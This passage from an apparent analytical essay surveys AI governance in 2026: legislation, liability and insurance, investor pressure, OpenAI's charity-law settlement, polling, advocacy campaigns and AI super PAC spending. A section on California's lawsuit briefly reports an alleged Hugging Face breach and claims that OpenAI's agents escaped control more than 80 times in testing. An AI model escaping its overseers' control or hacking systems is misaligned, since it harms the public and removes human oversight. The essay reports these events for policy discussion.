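Obernolte himself calls the process in Congress "frustratingly slow". Eleven bills from his original package passed a House committee in the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The EU took more than five years to go from first proposing the AI Act to enforcing its rules for general-purpose models, and over that period AI progressed from writing clumsy paragraphs to hacking into companies.

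Governments can act quickly when they want to. SB 53 took effect about three months after California's governor signed it, and the AI Office sent its first requests within a month of getting its powers. Lawmakers can also set a general duty and let a regulator update the details, as the EU does with its Code. The FRONTIER Act would do this only in part, because officials could raise its computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them, according to Trahan's summary. A smaller model that became dangerous through better methods might therefore not be covered.

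Officials also need people who understand the technology. The Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, and Obernolte and Trahan's draft from June would have given the American testing centre $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The annual sum is ten times what the centre's predecessor got in 2024. A regulator can know less than OpenAI about building models, as long as it can recognise a bad answer from a developer and has the power to demand a better one.

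### Moving away, and capture

Companies could leave a place with strict rules, but leaving a large market is difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic are American but still have to answer the Commission's questions because they want European customers. A threat to leave is more credible against a single state or a small country. Schruers warns that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. A pause raises a different problem, because companies that pause can lose a race to foreign rivals. Casar says some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause for this reason unless other countries agree to one.

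Regulatory capture, in which a regulator or lawmaker comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a more serious problem. Nvidia's lobbying is the clearest recent example. In 2025 it led a campaign, with White House support, that removed an earlier chip measure from the defence bill. The measure's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. An industry group that includes Nvidia had also said that it might be technically impossible to track chips. In late November 2026, when Congress was about to require chip tracking, Nvidia announced that many foreign customers would have to use its own tracking software.

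Lobbying is not always regulatory capture, because companies know things that lawmakers need to hear, and a rule can be impractical even when the people who say so have money at stake. The chip episode suggests asking someone without a financial interest whether a safeguard is really impossible. The FRONTIER Act includes a version of this precaution, since Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verification organisations were independent of the AI industry.

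Having several regulators also helps, because a company that persuades the White House to leave it alone would still have to win over California, New York and the EU separately. Full federal preemption of state law would remove California and New York, so how much harm it does depends heavily on how well the federal regulator resists pressure.

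## Courts, insurers, investors and buyers

Even where lobbying blocks new rules, a developer still depends on people who can make carelessness expensive. Victims can sue it, insurers can refuse to cover it, investors can pressure its directors, and customers can switch to a competitor. State attorneys general can also take it to court under older laws that don't mention AI.

### What a victim has to prove

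Most claims for accidental harm rely on negligence. Suppose the family of someone killed by the virus sues the developer of the virology model. They would have to prove that the company owed the victim a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this failure caused the death. The company, which holds most of the evidence, could reply that its rivals used the same safeguards or that the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

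Under strict liability, the family wouldn't have to prove carelessness, only that the model caused the death. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. People who do these things must pay for the injuries they cause even if they took reasonable precautions, because the activities are unusual and dangerous even when done carefully. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat frontier AI the same way. Strict liability would suit frontier AI because nobody yet knows which precautions are adequate, and developers would have a reason to look for better ones instead of copying their rivals. But careful developers would also have to pay, and some might abandon useful models.

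Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on such lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see them mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. But he accepts some limits, writing in a post for LawAI that courts couldn't sensibly hold a developer responsible for prompting its rivals to race.

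### When the harm is larger than the company

If a precaution cuts the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 1% to 0.5%, society's average loss falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the precaution is worth up to $5 billion. But if a company can lose at most $100 billion, its own average loss falls only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. It would reject a precaution costing $2 billion, even though society would gain $3 billion on average. Strict liability doesn't help, because a bankrupt company can't pay whether or not it was careless.

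Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. If the law required $400 billion of cover on top of the company's own $100 billion, and the premium matched the risk, the precaution would save the company $2.5 billion (0.5% of $500 billion), so the company would spend the $2 billion it costs. Trout bases a version of this idea on nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, up to a cap, even without proof of carelessness, and would have to buy insurance. He expects insurers to study the risk, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation. Premiums set by insurers would also restrain the most optimistic developer, which is otherwise the most likely to go ahead.

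Weil's more unusual proposal is to charge developers for near misses. Courts would award punitive damages, meaning money beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident shows that a much larger one could have happened. If there are 100 such accidents for every catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the company can expect one near miss. If it has to pay $10 billion for each near miss, and the precaution halves their number too, the precaution saves it $5 billion on average. That saving equals the precaution's value to society, and the company is able to pay $10 billion.

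Critics object that nobody knows how many near misses occur for every catastrophe. If there are 1,000, the right charge for each near miss is $1 billion, and if there are ten, it is $100 billion. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one any less likely. Courts could reduce this problem by charging most for the accidents most closely linked to a catastrophe, but that takes more guesswork. Some catastrophes may also come without any near miss, which Weil himself considers a serious weakness.

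American law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. A $10 billion punitive award for an accident that caused $10 million of damage would be 1,000 times the compensation.

### California's lawsuit over a near miss

The Hugging Face breach was a near miss of this kind. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger or interference that affects a whole community. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

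The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the department's investigation. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

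The fines could be tiny. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them, though a different way of counting could produce a much larger total. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works. The order to change how it works matters most for safety, because it could prevent deaths by making OpenAI test its models differently. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

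Other governments are suing over past harm to individuals. At least eight other states allege that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice, and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a case brought by British Columbia over a school shooting. These harms are small enough for OpenAI to pay for in full, so the threat of a lawsuit should do much more to prevent them than to prevent a pandemic.

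### Insurers are backing away

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by limiting what they cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, published optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes an "absolute" exclusion, drafted by the insurer Berkley, that applies to any use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, but said it had "no plans to implement" the change, according to *The coverage gap*.

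Many ordinary policies still cover losses involving AI, and some cyber insurers have added clauses confirming that they will pay for security failures caused by AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for such a claim. In the same article, an executive at the insurance broker Aon says that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

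These clauses mainly affect businesses that use AI, but developers can't buy policies large enough for them. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which is 0.05% of what the company in the example could lose. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A law requiring $400 billion of cover would therefore stop frontier development unless a government acted as insurer, in which case taxpayers would carry much of the risk.

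A small insurance policy can be useful because insurers often test a model before covering it. But an insurer that could lose at most $50 million has little reason to pay for an investigation that could find a catastrophic flaw.

David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could refuse to cover executives' personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem internally under the White House Accord. This would punish executives who ignored a warning, but it would also give them a reason to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing.

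### Investors and lenders

Shareholders of a listed company can propose resolutions, which are usually advisory. Two of the best-supported resolutions on AI were voted on in 2024. About 37% of the votes at Apple backed a request for a report on the company's use of AI, and about 36% at Microsoft backed a request for a report on where it gets its training data. That is high support for proposals that management opposed, but neither proposal was about catastrophic risk.

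Outside shareholders have less power at some frontier developers. The founders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, hold about 51% of the votes, so a proposal they opposed would get only 34% of the total even if it won 70% of the other votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Once OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, they will have to disclose major risks, and investors who lose money because a company hid an incident could sue.

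Large investors have so far mostly pushed OpenAI towards becoming a more ordinary business. In late 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt if OpenAI didn't restructure. SoftBank could also reduce a later investment if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025, as the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025) reported.

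Lenders have paid for many AI data centres, including one for Meta in Louisiana through a deal of about $27 billion in October 2025. They could require safety tests as a condition of a loan, but there is no well-known case of this. A lender mainly needs to know that the tenant will keep paying rent.

### What buyers can demand

A hospital chain or a bank could refuse to buy a model unless the developer shared an outside evaluator's findings and promised to report incidents within days. The seller might then do the same for all its customers. Governments can set such conditions on a larger scale. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI before using it for decisions that affect people's rights or safety, and to stop using systems that don't meet its requirements. But these rules are about how an agency uses a product, not how the developer trains or tests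 it.

Buyers can also push for fewer safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its model Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration then told agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon strengthened QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans removed the app about four times as often one day as the day before, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. OpenAI soon added wording against domestic surveillance to its contract. Employees and commentators had also criticised the deal, so the boycott may not have been the reason for the change.

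The campaign shows that customers will switch quickly over an issue they understand. But many of them went to another frontier developer, and their complaint was about politics and military use. A boycott over unsafe testing would be harder to organise, because customers rarely know how a company tests its models.

### OpenAI and the law of charities

OpenAI's restructuring gave outsiders unusual power over a developer. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and California's attorney general enforces a state law that requires charities to use their assets for their stated purpose. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

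In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the control of its non-profit. More than 50 non-profits, foundations and labour groups objected, and on 9 April 2025 they sent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They asked him to sue to halt the plan, establish the full value of the charity's assets and transfer those assets to independent non-profits. They cited a precedent from the 1990s, when California regulators required non-profit health companies that became businesses to fund independent foundations.

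OpenAI changed its plan in May and kept the non-profit in control. Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* reports that OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, credited "civic leaders" and talks with the two attorneys general. In the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition describes itself as a driving force behind Bonta's investigation. But the petition can't have started that investigation, which began about a year earlier, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Delaware's review began six months before the petition. Former employees and Elon Musk also opposed the plan. The coalition probably added pressure to an inquiry that was already under way.

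The attorneys general had a strong negotiating position because they could have gone to court, and a long case might have made OpenAI miss its investors' deadlines. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions OpenAI accepted that October. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from the campaign group Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, but found several weaknesses.

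| Condition | Weakness |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not investors' profits | Doesn't clearly cover other decisions, such as lobbying |
| The non-profit's safety committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds allow it | A document that isn't public defines some of its powers |
| The non-profit appoints the company's directors | Almost the same people sit on both boards, and a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors |
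| The non-profit gives Bonta 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission | He might still have to go to court to stop the change |
| Senior executives are available to meet Bonta's office every quarter | The meetings are private |

The coalition did not get the independent charity it wanted. The non-profit received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this right rewards the non-profit for favouring speed. Critics in Fortune (2026) complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the charity got fair value. Delaware hired an independent financial adviser to analyse the deal, but the state's announcement gave no valuation.

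OpenAI also had a year to add a second director who sat only on the non-profit's board. It appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, points out that this makes only two of the 11 directors. The conditions didn't prevent the Hugging Face breach, although the safety committee oversees how OpenAI develops its models as well as what it releases. Delaware has since served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

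### Before an attack, or only after it

If the virology model belonged to OpenAI, the company's safety committee could block its release, and the attorneys general could go to court if the committee neglected its duty to the mission. The attorneys general could sue before anyone was hurt, provided they knew about the test result. They would have no such power over Anthropic because it was never a charity.

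A public nuisance case could work against any developer, but it needs evidence of danger. Bonta had the Hugging Face breach as evidence. If a model had only done well in a private virology test, he would have much less evidence, and he might not hear of the result at all. Customers and shareholders might not know about it either until someone disclosed it.

Victims' families could sue an AI developer only after an attack. The prospect of lawsuits might make the developer more careful beforehand, but that incentive is limited by how much the developer could lose. It is weakest for the worst outcomes, and there is none for extinction because nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

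An insurer could act early, because it can ask for test results before it agrees to cover a model. For now, a developer that objects can go without insurance. If a law required insurance to train a frontier model, an insurer's refusal would stop the project, and lawmakers would have to decide whether anyone should build a model that no insurer will cover.

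## Public opinion, campaigns and elections

Politicians are more likely to impose rules that AI developers dislike, such as mandatory insurance, if they think voters will reward them for it. For voters to do so, they have to believe that AI is dangerous, care enough to let it affect their vote, and organise behind a demand that a politician can act on. By late 2026 most Americans believed AI was dangerous, but few ranked it among the issues that mattered most to them.

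### What Americans believe

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

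Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. When asked to choose, 73% said developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite.

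A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September seems to contradict this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. But they also wanted development to slow down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Respondents to the CBS survey could favour both safety and a lead over China, whereas those in the Reuters/Ipsos survey had to choose between them. Politicians on either side of the argument can therefore cite a majority.

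Wording matters just as much for the most extreme risks, because people can believe that AI could end humanity without thinking it likely. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of registered voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended in early October said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. But in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computers and 65% for AI eliminating many jobs.

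These worries predate the Hugging Face breach. The 62% figure had hardly changed since a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In July 2023, 72% of 1,001 people preferred to slow AI down, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), though a think tank that favours caution commissioned that survey.

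By contrast, concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in a finding attributed to the Seismic Foundation, a group that studies attitudes to AI. The Reuters/Ipsos results make such a large fall after August 2025 unlikely, although an earlier one is possible. A change in the question could also explain the fall. If pollsters ask people whether they worry about losing control of AI, and later ask them to pick their main worries from a list, the share will drop even if nobody has changed their mind.

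In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when people were asked to pick three bodies they trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and 21% chose AI companies.

### How much they care

Salience is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or act, as distinct from what they think about it. The salience of AI rose sharply in 2026. Navigator, a progressive polling project, asks people which five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, the largest increase for any issue. The December wave covered 1,000 registered voters (Navigator Research, 2026),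 so the rise is far too big to be sampling error.

Ten of the 14 points came after August, so the breach and the insiders' warnings may have made people pay attention. But arguments over data centres grew in the same months, and the question doesn't separate the two. AI remained far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61% chose.

People's views of AI improved as it became more important to them. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that the share with a favourable view rose from 42% to 46% between September and October, while the unfavourable share fell from 51% to 45%. Support for more regulation was nearly as high among frequent AI users (62%) as among all respondents (66%).

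How much voters appear to care about AI depends heavily on the question. In May, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). They did not have to choose between AI and other priorities. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), which covered AI alongside other issues, 44% called AI very important to their vote, against 84% for the economy. About four in ten voters wanted AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills's *AI barely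 drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

| What pollsters asked, in short | Poll, 2026 | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is regulating AI urgent? | Fox News, May | 77% |
| Did AI and data centres weigh heavily on your choice of candidate? | NBC exit poll, November | More than half |
| Is AI very important to your vote? | Pew Research Center, before the midterms | 44% |
| Should new AI laws be a high priority for Congress? | AP-NORC, October | About 40% |
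| Which five issues should the president and Congress focus on? | Navigator Research, October | 21% |
| What drove your vote? | Cygnal, November | 1% |

The NBC and Cygnal results can both be right, because a voter might count AI as one of several reasons for choosing a candidate but name the cost of living as the main one. In June, before the breach, 1% of respondents in Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) also chose AI as the single biggest issue facing the country. The events of the summer and autumn seem to have led many more people to count AI among the issues that matter to them, but not as the most important one.

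Politicians rarely lose elections for ignoring an issue like that, but voters may still welcome action on it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### What the campaigns ask for

The careers charity 80,000 Hours argues that campaigners should concentrate on making AI risk a higher priority for the public, because majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast. It says the American government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty if that became its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to build such systems and the chips they need come from a handful of factories. The charity therefore asks worried people to share their concerns with friends and colleagues, post about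 them under their own names and visit their representatives.

Some groups, such as London-based Control AI, focus on lawmakers. Control AI briefs them individually and asks them to sign a public call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. More than 100 British parliamentarians had signed by December 2025. Their signatures show other politicians that they can voice concern about AI without looking eccentric, but signing is much easier than voting for a law that a large company opposes.

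PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, relies more on volunteers and street protest. It wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. In June 2025 its supporters demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing a full safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter making the same complaint. A company could publish such a report within days, but a treaty would need rival governments to agree.

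Other campaigns gather signatures behind a shared text. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did people with little else in common, such as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The Pro-Human Declaration, published in early 2026, asks for a similar ban, along with mandatory off switches, limits on the concentration of power, and legal liability for AI companies. The longer list gives more people a reason to sign, but makes it harder to tell which demand they care about most.

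Campaigns that only collect signatures have a poor record. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. The letter did get a great deal of press coverage, which may have helped later campaigns.

Opponents of a ban on superintelligence can also present it as a ban on AI, which very few people in the CBS survey wanted. Campaigners would have to persuade voters that a country can forbid one kind of system and still keep the medical research and office assistants they like.

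### Can protest and lobbying change policy?

The effect of protest is hard to measure because people protest most where they already have support. Andreas Madestam and colleagues addressed this by using the weather on 15 April 2009, when the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States. Rain kept people at home but was unrelated to local politics, so the researchers could compare similar places with large and small rallies. Where it stayed dry, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes the following year, and members of Congress voted more conservatively afterwards.

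This is good evidence that turning up can matter. But the Tea Party had a large party ready to adopt its demands, and its supporters could punish Republicans in primaries. AI campaigners want support from both parties, so they don't have an obvious party to work through in the same way.

The way people protest also affects public opinion. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that peaceful ones raised concern about civil rights and support for Democrats among nearby white voters. Violent protests increased concern about crime and pushed those voters towards Republicans. If the same applies to AI, violence by campaigners, such as an attack on a data centre, would probably help the companies they oppose.

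Contacting politicians can work on a small scale. 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which more than 90% of congressional staff said a visit or personal email would help sway an undecided member. Staff have an obvious reason to tell voters that their messages matter, so an experiment is more convincing. In Daniel Bergan's study of a lobbying campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire, supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators, who were noticeably more likely than the others to vote for the bill. Emails would probably have less effect on a frontier AI law, which has much richer opponents.

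Lobbying in Washington usually fails to change policy. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues and found that most policies hadn't changed after four years. The side with more money had only a small advantage, but people who wanted to keep the existing policy had a large one. At the federal level, people who oppose new AI laws have that advantage.

### The nuclear freeze

Campaigners against superintelligence often compare their cause to the nuclear freeze. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot, and it spread through churches, town meetings and professional associations. About a million people rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982. That November, the freeze won in eight of the nine states that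 voted on it.

The movement's next problem was salience. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Millions of people must have favoured a freeze but voted for Reagan because they cared more about other issues.

The two countries never froze their arsenals, but in 1987 they agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. Lawrence Wittner argues that it pushed Reagan towards negotiation, and Reagan did soften his language as the 1984 election approached. Others think that Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power and Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons mattered much more. Both views could be true if the movement made an agreement politically attractive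 but couldn't bring one about without a willing partner in Moscow.

A government that wanted a nuclear freeze could stop ordering weapons. To pause AI, it would have to stop private companies that expect enormous profits. Checking that the other side was complying would also be harder, because satellites can photograph a data centre as well as a missile silo but can't show what the data centre's computers are training. But the freeze movement had no allies like the AI executives who have publicly called for a slower pace.

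### Who paid for the election campaigns

Much of the political money around AI goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms.

The super PAC Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave $25 million, according to NDTV Profit.

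Public First wants stronger safeguards, and much of its support comes from people connected with Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that the money not go towards elections. The condition has some value, but a group that no longer has to raise money for its other work can concentrate its fundraising on elections.

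Anthropic may sincerely want regulation and also expect to cope with it better than its rivals. The candidates its allies support might still pass useful laws. But a voter who wants to ban superintelligence can't assume that a network backed by a frontier developer shares that aim.

Reports of how much the networks spent differ widely:

| Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than $63 million | Public First's midterm spending | The group's own figure |
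| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's midterm spending | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | The tracker Tech Influence Watch, cited by Stan |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries | Federal filings analysed by Sledge |

The first two figures add up to $117 million, $38 million more than the tracker's total. Part of the difference is that the tracker covers only seats in Congress, so it excludes spending such as the over $2 million Leading the Future spent supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Most of the gap remains unexplained, though the groups' totals may also include general advertising and running costs. For spending on particular congressional races, $79 million is the safer figure.

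Either amount is small compared with the more than $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the same elections, or the $166 million that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent.

### Bores and Graham

The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who came second in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of the filings puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

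Leading the Future defeated a state legislator who wrote a law it disliked, which may frighten other state legislators. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Congress didn't gain an opponent of regulation. The network also lost some support because of its victory. After the race, Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million amid protests from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, later said he wouldn't donate again. Two others who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

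In November, the industry lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. NDTV Profit gives "more than $4.1 million". Graham lost a heavily Republican state to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

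The result does not show that voters punished Graham for her AI money, because Democrats did well almost everywhere that night and will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats in the new Congress. Stan also cites Fortune's count of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. If candidates' positions on AI had decided those races, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better.

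### Why win rates mislead

Both networks claimed success. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won (59%). Leading the Future had 41 winners out of 48 (85%) when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still undecided, including the Senate race in Mississippi.

Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't show that its money achieved more, because it spent its roughly $10 million for the general election mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. If a group supports 48 candidates who would each have a 90% chance of winning without its help, it can expect about 43 wins even if its money changes nothing.

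Public First's result doesn't prove much either. If all 17 races had been even, the candidates backed by a group with no influence would still have won at least ten of them about 31% of the time. To measure the effect of the money, researchers would need to compare the funded candidates with similar ones who weren't funded. Leading the Future's win rate also leaves out its most important result, because in that race the group tried to defeat Bores instead of supporting a winner.

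Money spent in a safe seat may buy access to the incumbent. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, activists asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When an office learned that the attendees had donated to campaigns, senior officials were more than three times as likely to meet them. A super PAC that helps a secure incumbent may hope for similar access, which is especially useful to a group that wants to block or weaken a bill.

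Candidates don't always do what their donors want. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation after Leading the Future paid for his advertisements. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress will fear voters more than AI money on this issue. That depends on whether voters care enough about the issue to remember at the next election how their members voted.

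### What a vote against a data centre means

On the same day, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Democrats with tough positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said they expected AI to do society more harm than good.

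The data-centre votes are weak evidence of a public mandate to prevent an AI catastrophe, though some campaigners may want to claim one. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* lists the reasons respondents gave in their own words. The environment came first, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%, distrust of AI and its industry at 13%, and utility costs at 10%. Even the 13% includes people with many different complaints about AI.

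The prospect of higher energy bills also reduces support for data centres. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

A company could satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own electricity, using less water and building its data center somewhere quieter, but these changes would not make the models trained there any safer. A local ban also blocks careful and careless developers alike. Enough bans could slow the whole industry by making computing power scarce, but a ban in one town may only move the project to the next.

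The nuclear freeze referendums of 1982 were a much clearer signal, because they asked voters about the danger itself. No comparable vote on superintelligence has taken place. The nearest evidence is Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), a survey of 3,000 midterm voters, who agreed by a margin of 48 points that the country needs more regulation to protect against AI's risks and threats. However, the question didn't mention catastrophe or ask people to accept any trade-offs.

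The link between data centres and the Democratic victory is also uncertain. The August study found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But people who already disliked the Trump administration may have turned against data centres because the president promoted them.

### What politicians did next

After the election, politicians quickly took the steps that were easy for them. Lau and colleagues report that a cross-party group in the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members by the end of November. It plans to help write bills and advise Congress after AI incidents.

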